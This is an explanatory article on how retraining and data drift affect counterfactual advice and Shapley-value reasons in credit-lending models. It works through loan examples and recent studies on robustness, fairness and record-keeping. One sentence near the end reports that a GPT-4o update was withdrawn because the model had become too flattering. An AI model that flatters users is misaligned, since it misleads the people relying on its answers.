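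This happens because the original model used GitHub activity, an effect, to decide whom to refuse, so the people who received the advice were a weaker group than the earlier graduates. König and colleagues prove that advice about causes remains valid if the model doesn't use effects, though leaving them out may make the model less accurate. They also prove the same for some models that do use effects, for example when the relationships in the data take certain simple forms.

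It isn't obvious which of the loan model's inputs affect repayment. Paying off debt leaves a borrower with more money to repay the new loan. Staying in a job for a long time may partly be a sign of reliability, and someone who stays only to please the lender may not become more reliable. The advice to reach ten years in the job still worked after retraining changed 10 and 5 to 8 and 6, but it might stop working if many people followed it.

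Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, ask whether repeated retraining eventually settles down. In their model, the lender uses a linear formula with weights w, and people respond to its advice by taking the actions

a = (κ/2) · C⁻¹ G w

C describes how hard the actions are, G describes how changing one input affects the others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. People take an action further when it is easy and has a large effect on the score. After each round, the lender retrains on the changed data. If κ is below a certain limit, each retraining changes the weights less than the one before, until the model stops changing. Advice based on that final model would stay valid.

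Above the limit, the proof no longer guarantees that the weights settle. The limit depends on the costs, the shape of the loss function and how actions affect the inputs and the true outcome. Avasarala and colleagues report that, in experiments on real and partly artificial credit data, accounting for these causal effects reduced the incentive to game the model. Few lenders have the causal knowledge that the method requires.

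### Who should bear the risk

Most robust methods protect applicants by asking them to do more. In the loan example, protection against a decision by the lender costs the applicant 5,000 euros. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue that this is also unfair between groups. They prove that, for very flexible models, advice becomes safer only as it moves towards cases where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones. In most real data, those cases mainly reflect how the majority lives.

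The team tested three robust methods on 39 datasets. In most settings, the more often advice survived retraining, the larger the gap between groups in "social burden", which is the average size of the recommended change multiplied by the share of the group that is refused. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the proof. Some methods also kept recommending larger changes when nearly all their advice already survived, which meant more work for applicants with no extra safety.

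The simplest alternative is for the lender to approve the loan if the applicant makes the recommended changes, even if the model has changed. Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise to do so. Barocas and colleagues agree that the advice may not serve its purpose without some guarantee, but they don't say whether this is the right rule.

A promise to the applicant who now scores 28 would cost the lender little. Such a promise could cost much more after a recession, when the new model may be right to predict defaults. Approving someone who probably can't repay would also hurt the borrower.

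A lender that must accept anyone who completes its requirements may offer recourse to fewer people. Olckers and Walsh (2023) analyse such a lender in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*. In the case they consider most closely, completing the requirements improves applicants only to a limited extent. The lender then does best by refusing people with low scores, accepting people with high scores and offering recourse to those in between. This gives some people in the middle group a chance they wouldn't otherwise have had, but others have to complete requirements for a loan they would have got immediately if recourse hadn't existed.

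One real example of such advice is Path to Apple Card, which invites some refused applicants to follow a personal list of steps. One person had to pay off an old card and cut their other card debt from more than $4,000 to less than $670 in four months. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had been approved after completing the programme.

Ganesh and colleagues propose that the institution share the work. Developers often train several models before they choose one, and many of these may be about equally accurate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that an organisation in this position can choose among them on other grounds, such as fairness. Ganesh and colleagues would have it choose the model that honours the most earlier advice. If one person's advice has a probability p of surviving under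 a randomly chosen model, the chance that at least one of k independent models honours it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For advice with a 50% chance, ten models raise this to 99.9%. But the lender can use only one model for everyone, and applicants who followed different advice may need different models. Suppose retraining produces three equally accurate sets of weights:

| Weights | Debt cut to 10,000 euros | Income raised to 70,000 euros | Ten years in the job |
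|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 28 | 24 | 36 |
| 11 and 4.5 | 31 | 33 | 27 |
| 9 and 7 | 32 | 27 | 42 |

Two of the three routes still work under each of the second and third models. For all three to work, a model would need a first weight of at least 10 and a second of at least 5, so neither could be lower than before. The lender would have to count how many people had followed each route and let the advice fail for the smallest group.

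Ganesh and colleagues found in experiments that choosing among ten models increased the share of advice that still worked after retraining, and choosing among 100 increased it further, without requiring applicants to do more. Advice with a middling chance of surviving retraining benefited most, while advice that almost always failed continued to do so. They see some sense in these continued failures, because lending to people who are very unlikely to repay can be predatory.

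A lender could combine this approach with a promise that expires:

> If you owe 10,000 euros or less on 30 June 2027, and your income and job are the same as now, we will approve this loan even if our program has changed.

The lender would keep a list of these promises, check each new model against them and approve the remaining applicants as exceptions. This seems fairer than asking every applicant for a safety margin, since the lender decides when to retrain and can estimate the cost. But the promise wouldn't bind other banks, so an applicant who plans to apply to several might still be better off paying the extra 5,000 euros.

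## Reasons that change as data and model change

The applicant cut their debt to 10,000 euros, as the lender's letter suggested, but the retrained network refused them. Retraining affected the letter's reasons less than its advice. The next table compares the original refused application (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3) with the usual reference case (I = 4, D = 1, Y = 5) under three sets of weights.

| Weights | Shapley value of income | Debt | Years in the job | Gap to the reference case |
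|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 (original) | −5 | −37.5 | −7.5 | −50 |
| 8 and 6 (retrained) | −4 | −35 | −9 | −48 |
| 12 and 3 | −6 | −37.5 | −4.5 | −48 |

The change to 8 and 6 keeps the order of the reasons: debt, years in the job, income. For any weights a and b, the values are −0.5a for income, −2.5(a + b) for debt and −1.5b for years. Debt therefore always comes first, but income overtakes years in the job once a is more than three times b, as in the last row. A letter that gives two reasons would then list income instead of years in the job.

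Researchers use the term "explanation drift" for a change over time in the reasons for decisions on the same or similar cases. Retraining a model can cause it even without new data, but it can also happen when the model has not been retrained.

### What makes the reasons drift

Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives. If the network and the application stay the same, drift changes the attributions only if it changes the reference case. This can happen when a lender compares applicants with people it approved recently. Suppose wages rise until the typical approved applicant earns 60,000 euros instead of 40,000, with the same debt and time in the job. Under the original weights, this new reference case scores 70, and the refused applicant's Shapley values become −25 for income, −37.5 for debt and −7.5 for years. Income moves from third place to second.

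Retraining on new data changes the model's weights. If the new data reflect concept drift, the reasons for the model's decisions should change too, and a letter that still gave the old reasons would describe the old model.

Reasons can also change when a lender trains again on exactly the same data, because training begins with arbitrary weights. Suppose that for everyone in the lender's records, I happened to equal Y. One training run might end with weights of 10 and 5 and another with 5 and 10, and both networks would give every recorded applicant the same score. We can compare the refused applicant with an approved one (I = 5, D = 1, Y = 5) who scores 60 under both:

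| Weights | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | −15 | −37.5 | −7.5 |
| 5 and 10 | −7.5 | −37.5 | −15 |

Nothing in the records favours either network, yet the second reason for the refusal depends on which one the lender happened to get.

### Old explanations and new fraud data

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examines how data drift affects explanations, using a public set of financial transactions sorted by date. Ozechi trained a fraud detector on the first 354,324 transactions and split the rest into four later windows of 59,054 each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs shifted significantly in these windows. Two tests found no change in how the inputs related to fraud, so concept drift probably played little part.

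The detector was an isolation forest, not a neural network. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags transactions that take only a few splits to isolate. An explanation method designed for such models ranked the inputs by their importance to each score. To measure how faithful the ranking was, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked inputs with their median values from the training period and recorded how much the score changed.

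Explanations from the original detector were less faithful to retrained detectors than fresh explanations were. Replacing the inputs that the old explanations ranked highest changed the retrained detectors' scores 72% to 77% as much as replacing those that fresh explanations ranked highest. That was still about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random inputs, so the old explanations were still of some use. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not appear to widen over the four windows.

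Faithfulness also fell by 9.1% between the first and last windows for the original detector, which never changed. The test may account for some of this fall, because the replacement values came from the training period. The effects were also small in absolute terms, since replacing the top five inputs from a fresh explanation changed the score by only about 4%.

Ozechi concludes that faithfulness needs to be monitored separately because measures of detection can't reveal its loss, although in this study the two declined together. The original detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A bank that monitored only detection would have known that something was wrong, but not whether its explanations were still faithful.

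### Networks that learn one task after another

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks, such as recognising 20 bird species and then another 20, without keeping most of the earlier data. Such networks tend to forget what they learned first. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that the reasons for their decisions can change even when they remain accurate. For instance, a network that used to recognise a bird by its beak may come to rely on the leaves behind it.

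One remedy is to store some old images together with the network's own heat maps, and to penalise the network if its maps for those images change later. But Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) point out in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* that if the network was already wrongly relying on leaves when the map was stored, the penalty trains it to keep doing so.

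The C³L method takes its targets from outside the network. A language model lists visible features of each species, such as "curved beak", and an image model marks where they appear in the stored images. Training then rewards the network for relying on the marked regions. The training objective also discourages the network from changing which parts of the background it uses.

On 200 bird species, a standard image network trained with C³L reached an accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 72.2% for RRR, an earlier method that preserves the network's own heat maps. With C³L, the network lost an average of 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, compared with 9.1 for RRR. Its heat maps also overlapped more with the annotated birds (58.8%, compared with 52.6%), but this is weaker evidence, because C³L trains the network to produce maps of roughly this kind. The overlap was measured on the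 final network, so it doesn't show how the maps changed from task to task.

A more convincing test used photographs of skin conditions, in which skin tone is a misleading clue. C³L reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 38.7% for RRR and 58.1% for a method designed specifically to remove such biases.

C³L requires a store of old images, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and two additional AI models. Someone must also decide in advance what counts as a good reason, which is fairly easy for birds but much harder for loans. A lender that trained its network to give income more weight than time in the job would be making a policy choice, and might be preserving a reason that concept drift had made obsolete.

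### Equally accurate networks with different reasons

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied how chance affects a network's predictions and the reasons for them in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained networks in groups of 100 on five tasks, including spoken letters and small photographs. Within a group, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the units randomly switched off during training, or all of these. They then compared the networks whose accuracy was closest to the best.

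In one set of photographs, at least two of these networks gave different answers for up to half of the test images. This is a loose standard, since it is enough for one network among 100 to differ from the rest. The team compared reasons only between pairs of networks that gave the same answer, and found that their most important inputs could still differ. On the three tasks with tabular data, different starting weights generally caused the most disagreement. On photographs, the source of randomness mattered less.

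Networks of different designs may disagree more. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, adapted six pretrained image networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They trained each design ten times. Among the designs that predicted well, heat maps were usually similar from one run to the next, but they generally agreed weakly between designs, even when accuracy was similar. The similarity within a design is limited evidence of stability, because only a small final part of each network was retrained and all ten versions therefore extracted the same features from a picture.

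Full retraining can produce larger differences, as it did for the heart-trace networks in *Signal or noise?*. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained image networks of another type, vision transformers, three times on the same data, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In one set-up, the three runs produced all three of the paper's patterns, which it calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

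A refusal letter that accurately describes the network that decided gives the actual reasons, even if another equally good network would have had different ones. Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting how often each input ranks near the top across many networks, and treating cases where the networks disagree as uncertain. An auditor could use such a report, but if only one network makes the decisions, the report shouldn't replace that network's own reasons in a letter, because an average over 100 networks may describe none of them. The lender could instead let all the networks vote on each application, but it would have to train and run them all.

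### When only the calculation has changed

Reasons can differ between two calculations even if the network and the application are identical. SHAP often estimates Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of reference cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation five times, with a different sample of 100 cases each time. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit data, the leading input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A better way of choosing the sample reduced this to 32.0%.

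The leading input was much more stable on two small datasets, where it kept first place in about 96% to 97% of runs. On small datasets, retraining the network generally caused more disagreement than repeating the calculation, but on large ones it generally caused less. A lender with many customers could therefore mistake noise in its explanation method for a change in its model.

Replacing the sample with a few typical cases made the results more stable, but the top three inputs then often differed from those calculated with all the training data. An explanation can be stable because it is always calculated with the same cases, even if using all the data would give a different result.

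### Keeping explanations up to date

Stefanowski (2026) points out in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that most explanation methods assume the data and the model are fixed. Recalculating explanations after every update would address this, but it can be slow. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, one run of 9,000 credit cases took about 24 hours on a single high-end chip, or nearly ten seconds per case.

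A cheaper approach adjusts the attributions a little with each new case. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, measure how much each input helps to reduce the model's error. For every new case, the program reveals the inputs one at a time in random order, filling in the rest from a store of recent cases. It records how far the error falls when each input appears. If this fall is Δ, then

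New estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · Δ

Choosing α is a compromise between speed and noise. If α is 0.01, half of an outdated estimate remains after 69 cases. If α is 0.001, reaching that point takes 693 cases, but the random error is about two thirds smaller.

The method has two drawbacks for a lender. It describes the model as a whole, so its results can't go in a letter about one refusal. It also requires the true outcome of each case. The lender finds out only months or years later whether a borrower repays, and never finds out for the people it refuses.

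Another way to save time is to do the slow calculation only when something seems to have changed. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) calculates SHAP values when a statistical test detects a shift in the inputs, and otherwise uses a faster measure available for its tree-based model. Such a test can miss concept drift, because the same kinds of people may keep applying for loans while their chances of repaying change.

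### Explaining the update itself

A developer who is about to replace a model may want to know what the update changes. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old attributions from the new ones:

Δφ = φ(new model) − φ(old model)

When the loan network changes from 10 and 5 to 8 and 6, the Shapley values change by +1 for income, +2.5 for debt and −1.5 for years in the job. The developer can see that time in the job now counts for more in this comparison. The changes add up to +2 because the reference case's score has fallen from 50 points to 48, while the applicant's score is still 0. A borrower who received these numbers could easily think that their own application had improved.

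Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of models, none of them deep networks. In five pairs, a trivial change, such as a different search routine, left the ten most important inputs unchanged. Making decision trees deeper redistributed importance the most. The researchers calculated attributions by replacing one input at a time, which misses joint effects, so they also checked how far the differences departed from the change in the model's output. A large mismatch is a reason to interpret the individual attributions cautiously.

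Counterfactuals can also describe the change. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) tracks how groups of cases would need to change to get the other decision. In one artificial example, two groups swapped outcomes while the overall distribution of inputs stayed the same. The direction of the necessary changes shifted about as far as it could, but a monitor that checked only the inputs would not have detected the change.

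### What to monitor

A lender can keep a fixed set of past applications and explain them again with each new model. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), which follows a model during training, measures drift for each case as

1 − rank correlation between the old and new attributions

and averages the result over the set. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) instead averages the distance between the attributions of successive versions.

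Which update matters more can depend on the measure used. For the refused applicant, the change from 10 and 5 to 8 and 6 keeps the inputs in the same order, so the rank measure is 0, but the attributions move by 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 points in total. A change to 12 and 3 swaps the last two inputs, which gives a rank measure of 0.5, but the attributions move by only 4 points. A lender that gives two reasons in its letters should check directly whether those two have changed. In Hwang and colleagues' data, too, small movements in the numbers often changed the leading inputs.

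This matters to lenders because their letters have to state reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares 100 models of credit-card default trained with different random seeds, and treats reasons that vary with each recalibration as a compliance risk. After concept drift, however, reasons that stay the same may be the ones to worry about.

A drift score shows that someone should look at the model, and a faithfulness test can help them decide what to do. The lender could replace the top-ranked inputs with reference values, as Ozechi did, and compare the effects for the old and new explanations. At the speed Hwang and colleagues reported, explaining 500 applications would take about 80 minutes per update, which seems practical. Repeating the calculation with the same model would show how much of the drift is noise.

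### Records for explaining a past decision

Suppose the refused borrower challenges the decision two years later. To reproduce its original explanation, the lender needs the exact model, the inputs, the reference case and the explanation method. The table shows what happens to the Shapley values if one of these is missing and the lender uses the current version instead.

| What the lender substitutes | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
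|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it kept everything | −5 | −37.5 | −7.5 |
| The retrained weights, 8 and 6 | −4 | −35 | −9 |
| The applicant's current debt, 10,000 euros | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| A reference case who earns 60,000 euros | −25 | −37.5 | −7.5 |
| Integrated gradients instead of Shapley values | −7.5 | −34.5 | −8 |

The third row would be the most damaging because it removes the main reason for the refusal. The original debt target is also not enough under the retrained weights, so the lender might wrongly conclude that the target in its letter had always been false.

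If a lender averages over many reference cases, it has to store all of them and the weight it gave to each. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) adds that attributions can account for the whole gap between an applicant and the reference cases even if those cases were poorly chosen, so the record should also include how the lender chose them. Storing the cases may mean keeping other customers' data longer than the lender otherwise would, which is a reason to use an invented or average case instead.

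Storing the trained weights is simpler than recreating them. According to Apicella and colleagues, anyone who wants to repeat a training run should record the software, the hardware, and the separate random settings for the starting weights, the data order and the units switched off during training. Even then, the result may differ on another computer.

The law requires some of these records. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the reasons they gave for 25 months, although an applicant may have up to five years to sue. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Neither law explicitly mentions reference cases or the settings of an explanation method, so a lender could keep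 every record these laws specify and still be unable to repeat its calculation.

### Planned updates and hosted models

In the US, a manufacturer can update a medical device without a new application if the Food and Drug Administration has already authorised the changes under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. In its final guidance from December 2024, the agency also asks manufacturers to keep users informed about updates.

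The guidance focuses on whether the device remains safe and effective. It doesn't specifically require evidence that explanations stay the same, so an updated device could pass every performance test even if its heat maps had shifted to another part of the scan. A manufacturer could add a test for such shifts to its plan. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start.

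Users of hosted language models depend on what the supplier chooses to announce. Suppliers commonly offer business customers dated or numbered versions, as well as general names that they redirect to newer versions. A lender that uses a general name may therefore get a different model without changing anything. Suppliers also announce when they will retire old versions, and Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice for public models. People who use a chat app have less control. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that the model had become too flattering.

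A lender can't learn from such notices which of its past decisions would now come out differently. It can test this by submitting the same applications to both versions while both are available. Once the supplier retires a version, the lender can no longer test it. A lender that uses a hosted model to refuse a loan should therefore record the exact version, test the stated reasons straight away and keep the results.
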